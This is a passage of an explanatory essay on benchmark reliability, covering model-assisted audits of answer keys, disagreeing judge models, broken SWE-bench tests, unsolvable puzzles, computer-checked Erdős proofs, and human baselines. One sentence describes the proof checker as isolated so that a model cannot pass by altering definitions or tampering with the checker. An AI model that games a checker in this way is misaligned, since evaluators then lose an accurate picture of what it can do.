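The original score was 2.6 points too low, and the "corrected" score is 3 points too high, because the audit removed only one of two kinds of error that had partly cancelled each other out.

Memorisation makes errors harder to find this way in old public tests, because a model that learned a wrong answer from the benchmark is unlikely to flag it. *Are We Done with MMLU?*, the MMLU-Redux paper, found that models sometimes matched the original key on questions where that key was wrong. It gives this as possible evidence that the models had seen the questions and answers in training.

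The objection also concerns how auditors settle disputes. When a reviewer sees that twelve models agree on a question outside the reviewer's field, it is easiest to accept their answer. The new answer key then partly reflects the models' answers. The high scores on some repaired questions in HLE-Verified raised the same suspicion.

*From Small to Large* shows how hard it is to rule this out without specialists. All twelve of its models missed 107 medical questions, and on 94 of these, at least eight models chose the same answer. A newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, then reviewed the keys and judged 65 of the 107 (61%) to be wrong, outdated or ambiguous, compared with 60 (13%) of the 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. This difference suggests that questions missed by every model are more likely to have questionable keys. But Opus 5.5 may have learned the same misconceptions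 as the other models, and *From Small to Large* acknowledges that models trained on overlapping web data can share a mistake.

The objection applies less to FrontierMath than to a multiple-choice exam, because a model will rarely match a wrong answer key by chance. Mathematicians can also check a specific objection without trusting the model that raised it. Finding the bad step in a long solution may take days, but confirming the error can take minutes once someone has pointed to it. This is the best argument for using strong models to audit mathematics. It is weaker for a medical question where the dispute is about which of two treatments doctors prefer.

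However, a model audit doesn't help with problems that the reviewing models couldn't follow. Errors in these problems will tend to survive and lower scores. An audit can therefore leave scores too high on questions that models tend to get wrong in the same way, and too low on questions they can't do at all.

### Making a model audit less circular

The simplest protection is to have people settle the disputes without knowing which answer is the key and which is the model's. A reviewer can solve the question from scratch or compare the two answers in random order. The auditor should also include some undisputed questions, because otherwise reviewers will soon learn that every question they receive is suspected of having an error. When a question takes days to solve, full blind review isn't realistic, but the reviewer should at least have to verify the alleged error and explain it in writing.

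Auditors can estimate how many errors the models missed by checking a random sample of the unflagged questions. In the earlier example where 75% of the flags were correct, 840 questions went unflagged and 80 of them had wrong answer keys. An auditor who checked 100 of the 840 would expect to find nine or ten errors, which implies about 80 in total, with a margin of around 50 either way. This rough estimate is far better than assuming there are no errors. Even if the auditor found none in the sample, the remaining questions could still contain up to about 25.

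Yue and Vance's comparison with MMLU-Redux showed that unanimity missed 60% of the known errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) similarly tested signals derived from models' answer probabilities. These signals were better than random inspection at finding questions that MMLU-Redux's experts had marked as flawed, but they caught only two to four of the nine in the sample. Nine flawed questions are very few, but in both studies models missed more than half of the known errors.

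An auditor of an adversarial benchmark should also use models newer than the ones used to select the questions. A newer model will solve some of the sound questions that defeated the panel, so its answers will match the key more often, which lowers u, the rate of false flags. If u drops from 40% to 20% in the example above, the chance that a flagged key is wrong rises from 27% to 43%. A further drop to 5% would bring that chance back to 75%.

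Choosing a model from another company isn't enough to make its errors independent of the first model's. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested whether an auditor from another model family would share fewer errors with the judge it was checking, and found that it didn't. A Gemma model and a large Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The second model helped most when its errors were least like the first one's. Replacing the judge gained 10 points in the least similar arrangement and 3 points in the most similar, but only six arrangements were compared. Someone auditing a benchmark can measure the overlap on questions whose answers experts have settled, by counting how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer.

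Asking models to reconsider can also help if they get new evidence. *Unanimously Wrong* showed models documents that contradicted their unanimous answer. On the three ordinary medical tests, wrong answers changed 14.0–26.5% of the time and right ones 3.3–5.5%. Only telling a model to play devil's advocate changed none of 746 unanimous answers. *Unanimously Wrong* treats the method as a way to decide when to abstain, and an audit could use it to prioritize disputes. It can't settle those disputes, because at least 73% of the wrong answers stayed the same despite the contrary evidence.

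### Epoch AI's Benchmark Reviews

A month after it released the corrected FrontierMath, Epoch AI was hiring a researcher to write critiques and reviews of AI benchmarks (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, July 2026). The resulting programme, Benchmark Reviews, launched in October. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes it as an auditing initiative meant to provide "a consistent source of information on benchmark quality". Its reviews label each benchmark "verified", "flawed" or "not enough info".

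The third label may be the most useful, because many builders don't publish enough for anyone to judge their questions, and a reader can easily mistake the absence of known errors for a sign of quality. To judge an adversarial benchmark, a reviewer would need the names of the models used to select the questions, the share of submissions that survived, and some questions with their answer keys. If the benchmark is private, reviewers often won't see any questions or keys unless its owners give them access.

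A "verified" label also needs a date and a version number. FrontierMath might well have earned the label in 2024, when it had peer review, a second review of a random sample and a published error rate of 5%. Epoch AI is in an awkward position as a reviewer because it judges benchmarks that compete with its own. But it also found and published the errors in FrontierMath, its best-known benchmark, which few builders have done on this scale.

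## Testing the scoring and whether tasks can be solved

A benchmark can have a correct answer for every question and still mark good work wrong. The scorer may fail to recognise a right answer, or the task may be impossible under the stated rules. Models fail these questions regardless of ability, so selecting questions that models fail keeps the faulty ones. Comparing the answer key with a textbook or a stronger model's answer won't reveal either fault.

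### How a correct answer loses credit

Strict formats are the simplest cause of scoring errors. A program that looks for the final answer in a marked box will miss one that the model put in its last sentence. Many benchmark builders avoid this by having a second model judge whether a response matches the answer key, but the judge can be wrong too. Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, give the example of a problem about the height of a cone. GPT-5 answered (3 + √93)/6, which equals the key's 1/2 + √93/6, but the judge model Omni-Judge marked it wrong.

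Programming benchmarks usually run the model's code against tests, which can check for details that the instructions never mention. Some tests in the original SWE-bench, a set of real programming tasks, could also fail because of the operating system or the version of Python, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Limits on time, length or spending can stop a model before it reaches a correct answer.

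Scorers make the opposite mistake as well. If a is the model's true accuracy, r the share of correct answers that the scorer rejects, and q the share of wrong answers that it accepts, then

measured score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)q

If a scorer marks 5% of correct answers wrong and 3% of wrong answers correct, a model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 85.8%, and one with a true accuracy of 5% scores 7.6%. A slightly lenient scorer can therefore raise a score on a very hard test by half.

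### Two judges for the same answers

Omni-MATH is a set of 4,428 olympiad-level problems collected from contest websites without selection against models. In January 2026, Ballon and colleagues released a cleaned version, Omni-MATH-2. A mathematician read every problem twice and edited 647 (14.6%), for example to repair notation or restore missing information. The team also tagged 247 problems as unsuitable for ordinary scoring. Of these, 115 asked for a proof, 61 involved an image, 54 asked for an estimate, and 25 were unusable for other reasons, such as being empty or duplicated. A few had more than one tag.

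The tagged problems show that a scorer can be badly suited to a task. One contest awarded up to 20 points for a good estimate. GPT-5's estimate would have earned 18.44, but Omni-Judge compared it with the exact value and marked it wrong. On 28 of the 61 image problems, GPT-5 replied that it didn't have enough information, and the researchers confirmed that it didn't. Omni-Judge marked 27 of these replies wrong, and the other judge, GPT-5 mini, marked all 28 wrong.

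Ballon and colleagues then had both judges score five models' answers to the remaining 4,181 problems. The last column shows how each model's score on the hardest quarter of the problems changed when Omni-Judge replaced GPT-5 mini.

| Model | Score from GPT-5 mini | Score from Omni-Judge | Change on the hardest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.9% | 83.4% | −12.0 points |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 86.9% | 87.0% | +3.9 points |
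| GPT-5 | 84.5% | 83.5% | +2.3 points |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 83.0% | 77.5% | −9.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.3% | 74.9% | −6.7 points |

Gemini ranked first by three points with one judge and third, almost level with GPT-5, with the other. On the hardest problems, switching judges changed the gap between Gemini and Kimi by nearly 16 points. Keeping only hard problems would therefore make the ranking depend even more on the judge.

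The two judges agreed on about 92% of GPT-5's answers. Two mathematicians examined 100 of the 338 disagreements to find out which judge was wrong. In 14 cases, the problem or its answer key was faulty. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the remaining disagreements, mostly because it couldn't tell whether two expressions were equal.

GPT-5's total score differed by only about one point between the judges, even though they disagreed about hundreds of answers. The figures imply that GPT-5 mini accepted roughly 190 answers that Omni-Judge rejected, and that the reverse happened for roughly 150, so most of the disagreements cancelled out.

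GPT-5 mini is the better judge here, and there is no sign that it favoured GPT-5, which gained much less from the change of judge than Gemini, DeepSeek or Claude did. But the mathematicians looked only at cases where the two judges disagreed, so they couldn't find errors that both judges made. A better judge will also follow the answer key more reliably when the key is wrong. One problem asked for all pairs of positive integers (m, n) for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The key listed four pairs, although there are infinitely many. GPT-5 described them all, and GPT-5 mini marked its answer wrong, as the judge's instructions required.

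### Tests that reject working code

Each SWE-bench task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix. Hidden tests then check whether the model's change solves the problem and leaves existing features working. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. The review was meant to remove faulty tasks, so the selection was not adversarial.

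By early 2026 progress on the set had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every issue they raised. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on particular details of the implementation. A task from the code checker pylint asked for diagrams that show type hints. The tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentions, so many working solutions failed.
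- In 18.8%, the tests checked features that the description left out. One task from the algebra library SymPy described one bug, but the tests came from a change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks that o3 struggled with. The tasks confirmed as faulty make up 16.4% of all 500, and OpenAI didn't review the other 362 in the same way. Without a comparison group, the audit can't show how much more common faults were among the tasks that o3 struggled with, though Zhang and colleagues found a large difference of this kind in SWE-Gym. But if a benchmark builder had kept only these 138 tasks as a harder test, about three in five would have been faulty, even though three engineers had reviewed each one.

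A model can sometimes pass a faulty test. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description didn't specify. In its reasoning, the model wrote that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Its success therefore depended partly on having seen Django's documentation or code in training.

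OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks, but later withdrew this advice. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and human engineers identified 249. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks were free of faults, so the best model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Some of these passes probably came from tests that accepted an incomplete fix, which was the main fault the engineers found in 9.4% of the tasks.

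### River crossings with no solution

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to almost zero once puzzles became complex enough. These models write out long chains of thought before they answer. The researchers used four kinds of puzzle that they could make larger step by step, and a program checked every move of each solution.

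In one puzzle, actors and their agents have to cross a river. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. The boat held two people in puzzles with two or three actor-agent pairs and three people in larger ones. Models scored zero on the largest puzzles, as one would expect if accuracy kept falling as the puzzles grew.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that Apple's river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more actor-agent pairs and a three-person boat. *River Crossing Problems* (2018) proves this for the classic puzzle, in which cannibals must never outnumber missionaries. The proof also covers Apple's version. Wherever there are any agents, every actor present must have their own agent there too, so actors can't outnumber agents, and any solution to Apple's puzzle would also solve the classic one.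 The checking program therefore had to reject every list of moves in the unsolvable cases, and a model that correctly said the crossing was impossible would also have scored zero.

Lawsen's argument about length limits is weaker. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs, n disks require at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. At about ten tokens per move, 15 disks would take around 330,000 tokens, far more than the models' limit of 64,000. But the models were already failing at about eight disks, where the final list of moves takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this and suggests that the models stopped before they had to. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did very well, but Lawsen ran too few trials for a firm conclusion.

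Claude Opus wrote most of the comment, and an early version miscalculated the number of tokens. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying he intended it as satire. Marcus, in *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, dismissed it as "an error-ridden joke". Its objection to the river crossings is nevertheless correct.

In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues limited the river-crossing analysis to fewer than six pairs and the Tower of Hanoi to 12 disks. They argue that their main finding stands because the models mostly failed the river crossing from three pairs on, even though the three-pair puzzle can be solved in 11 moves. On the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which is too early for a length limit to explain.

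*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) repeated the river-crossing experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only puzzles that have a solution. With a four-person boat, the model reliably got 100 pairs across. This takes 197 crossings but hardly any planning, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over one pair at a time. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where there are few valid solutions.

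The impossible puzzles are no evidence about reasoning. The models that Apple tested did fail solvable puzzles with three pairs, but Gemini 2.5 Pro had little difficulty with puzzles of that size. The Tower of Hanoi result held up best. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time, which removed most of the pressure of producing long answers, and Gemini still failed consistently at around eight disks. All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about current ones.

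An exhaustive search would have prevented the error. With six pairs, each of the 12 people and the boat can be on either bank, which gives only 8,192 arrangements, and a program can search them all almost instantly. For a later puzzle set, *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) first worked out which combinations had a solution and added a four-person boat for the larger puzzles.

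### Five checks on tasks and scoring

A builder can find most of these faults with five checks, each of which misses something that another may catch.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Run a known correct solution through the scorer | A broken environment, or a scorer that rejects the official answer | Tests that accept only that solution, and wrong keys |
| Run an empty answer | Tests that pass when the model has done nothing | Tests that accept incomplete or wrong work |
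| Have a second person solve the task from the instructions alone | Missing information, unstated requirements and ambiguity | Assumptions that the solver and author share, and tasks beyond the solver's ability |
| Read transcripts of failures | Crashes, time or length limits, and correct replies that a task is impossible | Wrong answers that passed, and right answers that the reader can't recognise |
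| Re-score a random sample by hand | Scoring errors in both directions, and roughly how common they are | Rare errors, impossible tasks, and wrong keys if the reviewer trusts the key |

The pylint task would have passed a check that runs only the known solution, because the official fix contains the function that the tests import. The builder should therefore also run a correct solution by someone who hasn't seen the tests. For short answers, it is enough to score the answer key rewritten in a few equivalent forms, as with the height of the cone. If nobody has a solution, the builder should find another way to prove that one exists, or report the task separately.

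**An empty answer should fail.** SWE-bench builds in a version of this check by requiring that some of each task's tests fail on the unmodified code. This isn't enough, as SWE-Bench Pro's weak tests show. Submitting a deliberately incomplete fix would catch some of them. A judge model should also be tested on a confident wrong answer and on a response that lists several possible answers without choosing one.

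Having a second solver attempt the task is the most expensive check, and the solver shouldn't see the key, the tests or the author's solution. Reading a task doesn't fully replace attempting it, because a hidden requirement can look obvious to someone who already knows about it.

The builder should also read the transcripts of some successes. GPT-5.2's solution to the Django task looked like any other pass until someone read how the model had arrived at the parameter.

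Re-scoring a plain random sample of answers is inefficient on a very hard test. If a model scores 3% on 1,000 questions, a sample of 200 will contain only about six accepted answers. Checking all 30 accepted answers and a random 200 of the 970 rejected ones is better. Each correct answer found among those 200 stands for about five in the whole test, so finding four would raise the estimated score by nearly two points. A second judge model can also point reviewers to disputed answers, as in Omni-MATH-2, but reviewers still need a random sample to find errors that both judges make.

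The builder of an adversarial benchmark should test the scorer before using it to select questions, because a question can enter the test if the scorer rejects a model's correct answer. The first two checks take little enough work to run on every item. Reading the transcripts is most useful after selection, when only the items that models failed remain.

### Open problems with computer-checked proofs

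*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoids scoring models against somebody else's hidden answers by using 68 conjectures, posed or popularised by the mathematician Paul Erdős, that were all unsolved in August 2026. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. The problems were still selected based on failure, since every mathematician and model that had tried one had failed to solve it.

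The conjectures are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture, so it can still complete the task if the conjecture is false. A program called Comparator accepts a submission only if it proves exactly the official statement without extra assumptions. Comparator runs in a separate environment, so a model can't succeed by changing the definitions or tampering with the checker.

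Some other benchmarks of open problems ask for an object that a program can check, such as a graph with certain properties. If no such object exists, the task is impossible. One of these benchmarks is FrontierMath: Open Problems. Its builders estimate that 10–40% of its problems are unsolvable, according to Adamczewski and Bloom. In July 2026 the builders removed two problems because the checking programs might not have recognised correct solutions.

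In the first FrontierMath Erdős evaluation, five models each had one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), disproving one conjecture for $218 and proving another for $247. OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 solved none. GPT-6 Astra also disproved a third conjecture, but this cost $405 and didn't count. It was able to exceed the $300 limit because its prices weren't public during the run and the software used a cheaper model's prices to track spending. In further attempts with larger budgets and different setups, it solved two more problems. All its attempts, including the benchmark run, cost more than $220,000 in computing.

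By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had together solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's large release of proofs that month. Each solution is also evidence that the problem was solvable, which a low score alone cannot provide.

A model that finds a correct proof still gets no credit if it can't write the proof in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof of another Erdős problem. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed an advanced result that Lean's library didn't yet contain. Scores may therefore understate how much mathematics a model can do.

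The remaining risk to the scoring is that a problem is misstated in Lean. Comparator can confirm that a proof matches the Lean statement, but not that the statement matches the mathematical question. Fifty of the statements come from a public collection maintained by Google DeepMind. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI warned at launch that "errors may exist" and was looking for more expert reviewers.

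Some errors in the problem statements would be easy to notice. If a statement failed to exclude zero, for example, a model might disprove it with a trivial counterexample, and mathematicians reading the solution would see the mistake. An error that made a problem much harder would be less visible, because models would keep failing to solve it. All the statements are public, so outside experts can look for such errors without waiting for a model to solve the problem.

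## Comparing models with people on the same questions

A known solution shows that somebody has solved a task, but that person may have written the task. A human baseline, the score of a described group of people on the same items under stated conditions, is better evidence. If people match the answer key on 90% of a test and a model matches it on 20%, faulty items can explain only a small part of the model's failures. If people match it on 30%, the test could be very hard or contain many faulty items, so the model's 20% is much harder to interpret.

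A high human score shows that people can understand the questions and reach the expected answers. It doesn't prove that every answer key is right, because people can make the same mistakes as whoever wrote the key.

### What a baseline has to report

Many benchmark builders give no human baseline, or say almost nothing about how they got it. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked the reports behind 101 benchmarks for models that read images and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and one gave the screen resolution, which matters when an answer depends on a small detail.

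*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers for the number of people, how they recruited them, the testing conditions, and any differences from the model's test. The builder of an adversarial benchmark should report at least:

- who the people were, how many took part, and whether they could have seen the questions before
- how much time they had, which tools they could use and how many tries they got
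- what they earned, and whether correct answers earned more
- whether they answered the final items, and whether their answers helped to choose those items
- whether the "human score" is an average, the best person's score, or the share of items that at least one person solved

A benchmark's human score can vary widely depending on what it measures. ARC-AGI-1, which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is a set of puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. *H-ARC* (2024) recruited 948 Mechanical Turk workers for the 400 public evaluation puzzles, with about ten people attempting each puzzle. The forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed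 (updated)* gives their average as 64% and notes that 99% of the puzzles were solved by at least one worker. The human score on ARC-AGI-1 could therefore be 64%, 98% or 99%. The public puzzles are generally easier than the private ones, so the workers' lower average probably comes from who took the test and under what conditions.

People also need to answer the final items, not just the original pool. AFLite's filtering of SNLI lowered human accuracy by about ten points, so comparing the original human score with a model's score on the filtered test would have exaggerated the gap by that much.

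### How selection can manufacture a gap

Suppose a person and a model each answer every question in a pool of 1,000 correctly 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A benchmark builder keeps the questions that the person got right and the model got wrong, which make up 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the pool, or 210 questions. On those answers, the person scores 100% and the model 0%. If both try the 210 questions again, each should get about 147 (70%) right.

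The gap at selection is 100 points whatever the truth is:

| Person's accuracy | Model's accuracy | Share of pool kept | Gap at selection | Expected gap on fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 21% | 100 points | 0 |
| 80% | 60% | 32% | 100 points | 20 points |
| 60% | 80% | 12% | 100 points | −20 points |

In the last row, the model is better than the person, but the selected answers make the model look very weak. On a second try, regression to the mean raises the model's score, as it would on any test made of the model's own failures, and lowers the person's score.

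Requiring a person to solve each question is still a good idea, because it removes many faulty ones. But it is a mistake to reuse those answers as the human baseline. The builder should finalize the set of questions, then test new people on it and run the models again.

Including models that took no part in the selection also helps. If mistakes come from stable gaps in knowledge instead of luck, the original person and model will score 100% and 0% again, but a different person or model that knows an unrelated 70% of the material would score about 70%.

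### Item response theory

A success rate alone doesn't show whether people miss a question because it is hard or because it is flawed. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2025), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, give the example of "What is a capital of Georgia?", whose answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi. People might get this wrong as often as "Who founded Tbilisi?", which is hard but clear.

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, uses information about who got each question right. Each solver has an ability, β. Each question has a difficulty, θ, and a discrimination, γ, which is its power to separate strong solvers from weak ones. In the version that Sung and colleagues use, the chance of a correct answer is

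P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. The table shows how it changes for three solvers and three invented questions.

| Question | Ability 0 | Ability 1 | Ability 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Difficulty 1, discrimination 0.2 | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| Difficulty 3, discrimination 2 | 0.2% | 2% | 12% |

The first two questions have the same average success rate, but on the second, stronger solvers do barely better than weaker ones, as one would expect if solvers have to guess which of two meanings the author intended.

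A program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations from a table of right and wrong answers by finding the values that make those answers most likely. People and models can go on the same scale, even if some of them answered only part of the test.

Like other statistical checks, the method can't distinguish a wrong key from a very hard question when every solver fails.

### AdvScore

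Sung and colleagues built AdvScore on this theory to measure whether a benchmark is harder for models than for people for good reasons. The score for one question is

AdvScore = μ / (1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

The margin, μ, is a skilled person's predicted chance of answering correctly minus a skilled model's. The method represents each group by the average ability of its above-average members. Disagreement, δ, measures how much the predicted chance varies among the strongest people. The last term, κ, is larger for questions that better separate strong solvers from weak ones. It equals 1 − e^(−γ) when discrimination is positive, so it lies between 0 and 1.

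If a skilled person has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly, a skilled model has a 50% chance, δ is 0.1 and κ is 0.6, the score is 0.3 / 1.1 × 1.6, or about 0.44. A benchmark's AdvScore is the average over its questions, and a positive value means skilled people do better than skilled models.

A question that nobody can solve scores near zero because the margin is close to zero. A question on which ability makes no difference also scores near zero. This improves on selecting by model failures alone, which keeps a question with a wrong answer key even if people fail it too.

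The penalty for disagreement has a much smaller effect. δ can't exceed 0.5, so it can remove at most a third of a question's score. In the formula, δ also depends on predicted chances, which barely vary on an ambiguous question with low discrimination. One question asks for the colour of the sky in Aivazovsky's painting *The Ninth Wave*, but the sky has several colours. People matched the answer key, orange, 67% of the time and models 8%, and the question still got a positive score of 0.188.

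AdvScore is also a poor guide to which individual questions favour people. It gives each solver a single ability value for the whole test. If skilled models have higher ability than skilled people, the formula predicts that the models will do better on every question where ability helps. One question asks when the university where scientists discovered plutonium was founded. People answered correctly 45% of the time and models 17%, but its score is −0.365. Sung and colleagues treat such cases as evidence that raw success rates are misleading. A simpler explanation is that models did better on the benchmark as a whole, which made the margin negative even on a question that people found easier.

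#### Results for four benchmarks

Sung and colleagues built their own benchmark, AdvQA, by having five expert trivia writers produce 399 questions while watching how small language models and search systems responded. An editor removed or fixed weak questions. Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then competed against models and flagged questions they considered badly posed. The final set has 182 questions.

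Sung and colleagues compared it with three older datasets. TrickMe contains trivia questions that people wrote to fool a model, FM2 contains claims to check, and Bamboogle has two-step questions such as "What is the capital of the second largest state in the US by area?"

| Benchmark | AdvScore | Disagreement (δ) | Margin (μ) | Separation of strong and weak (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvQA | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 |
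| TrickMe | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| FM2 | −0.07 | 0.01 | −0.05 | 0.22 |
| Bamboogle | −0.21 | 0.11 | −0.12 | 0.93 |

They also recalculated the scores for each year from 2020 to 2024, adding models as they came out. TrickMe had the highest score in 2020, but its score then fell sharply. FM2 and Bamboogle had negative scores from 2022 onward. AdvQA's score fell the least and was the highest in 2024.

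The comparison over time favors AdvQA. Its questions were written in spring 2023, so the scores for 2020 to 2022 come from models that were already old by then. AdvQA was only about a year old at the last measurement, while TrickMe dates from 2019. The results also stop at models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, so they don't show whether AdvQA is still hard for current models.

The two benchmarks also drew their human answers from different groups. AdvQA's came partly from teams of trivia experts, and Bamboogle's came from 165 crowd workers. One person, asked who directed the highest-grossing film, answered "No idea". Part of the difference between 0.31 and −0.21 may therefore come from who answered the questions. Sung and colleagues acknowledge that needing expert answers makes AdvScore hard to use, but its rankings of benchmarks are difficult to trust unless comparable groups of people answer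 the questions.

### ARC-AGI-2: testing tasks on ordinary people

Chollet and colleagues wanted puzzles that are "easy for humans, hard for AI". For ARC-AGI-2, the harder successor to ARC-AGI-1, they tested 407 members of the public in person. Each session lasted 90 minutes and paid $115 to $150, plus $5 for each task solved. The participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids and solved 62% of them, with a median time of 2.3 minutes per attempt. A task qualified for the benchmark only if at least two people had solved at least one of its test grids within two tries.

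Between two and ten people attempted each of the final tasks. They succeeded on 66% of their attempts, or 75% when every task counts equally. The best models in the launch comparison scored 3%. This is strong evidence that faulty tasks did not cause most of the models' failures, since people with no special training could solve so many of the tasks.

The leaderboard, however, lists the human panel at 100%. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that this means each task was at least partly solved by at least two people, not that any one person scored 100%. The post estimates that the average person scored 53% or lower on the tasks used to rank leading models, because about 4.8 people had solved each task, out of the nine or ten who had typically tried it. The estimate is rough because the number of people who tried each task comes from the benchmark as a whole, not from these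 tasks alone.

The two-solver rule can also admit tasks that are too hard. If 10% of the public could solve a task and ten people try it, the chance that at least two succeed is 26%. Such tasks that pass would have an average recorded success rate of 23%, more than twice the true rate. For a task that half the public could solve, the rule makes almost no difference, because nearly all such tasks pass. A new group of people would therefore probably score only slightly lower overall, but noticeably lower on the hardest tasks.

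The post suggests that the average may also be low because some tasks have several equally good answers. If most tasks did, even an ideal solver might score only about 50%. Later results make it unlikely that most do. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 87.2% on the public leaderboard, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top entry in the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the private tasks. A system could learn the designers' preferences from the public tasks, but that seems unlikely to account for scores this high.

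### ARC-AGI-3: counting actions as well as successes

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports tests with 486 people on 414 candidate games, of which 135 went into the benchmark. Normally ten people tried each game, and at least two had to complete every level the first time they saw it. The foundation returned games that failed this test to their developers for changes.

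ARC Prize describes ARC-AGI-3 as 100% solvable by humans. That is fair in the sense that people can solve each game, but most attempts failed. In the data from ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, people completed 145 of 342 plays (42%) of the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only two of the 14 who played another did.

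The way people were paid may have lowered these figures. They earned $5 for each game they finished within a 90-minute session, so they had a reason to give up on a difficult game and try the next. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20. However, the foundation excluded people who rushed through the games with little effort, as well as attempts of 30 actions or fewer. These exclusions probably raised the human success rate.

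A model's score depends on how many actions it needs. For each level that it completes, the score is roughly

(human baseline actions / model's actions)²

The baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by people who completed it. If the baseline is 10 actions and the model takes 100, the model scores 1% for that level. ARC Prize originally used the second-best player's action count as the baseline, but switched to the median because one lucky run could have too much influence.

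The baseline for each level excludes people who failed it. A model that scores 100% has therefore completed every level about as efficiently as a typical successful person, which is much better than the average participant did. A model that scores 60% isn't necessarily worse than most people.

The test conditions also affected the comparison. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.5%. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol did three times as well when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7% with the standard software, which let it carry forward notes, and 98.6% with software that also preserved its reasoning between moves.

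People can remember their recent thoughts, so the software that preserves reasoning seems closer to the human conditions. Judging by ARC Prize's description, it also contains no advice about the games. Some of the original gap between people and models may have come from the models' lack of memory, though GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% with the standard software shows that the models themselves had improved greatly.

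ARC Prize was more careful about whether people had played before. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) explains that ARC Prize wouldn't use website players' data for the official baseline, because some might have practised anonymously before logging in.

### Questions that only experts can answer

The ARC-AGI approach wouldn't work for Humanity's Last Exam, which covers so many subjects that even a professor could answer only a small share of the questions. A sample of the public would answer almost none correctly, apart from lucky guesses on the multiple-choice questions.

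| | ARC-AGI-2 | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Who tried the questions | Members of the public | Mainly models; reviewers didn't have to solve them |
| Main condition for keeping a question | Two people solved at least part of it | The models failed it and reviewers approved it |
| Evidence that people can solve it | At least two successes per task | The contributor's own solution, and later audits of some questions |
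| Average human score | 66% of attempts | None reported |

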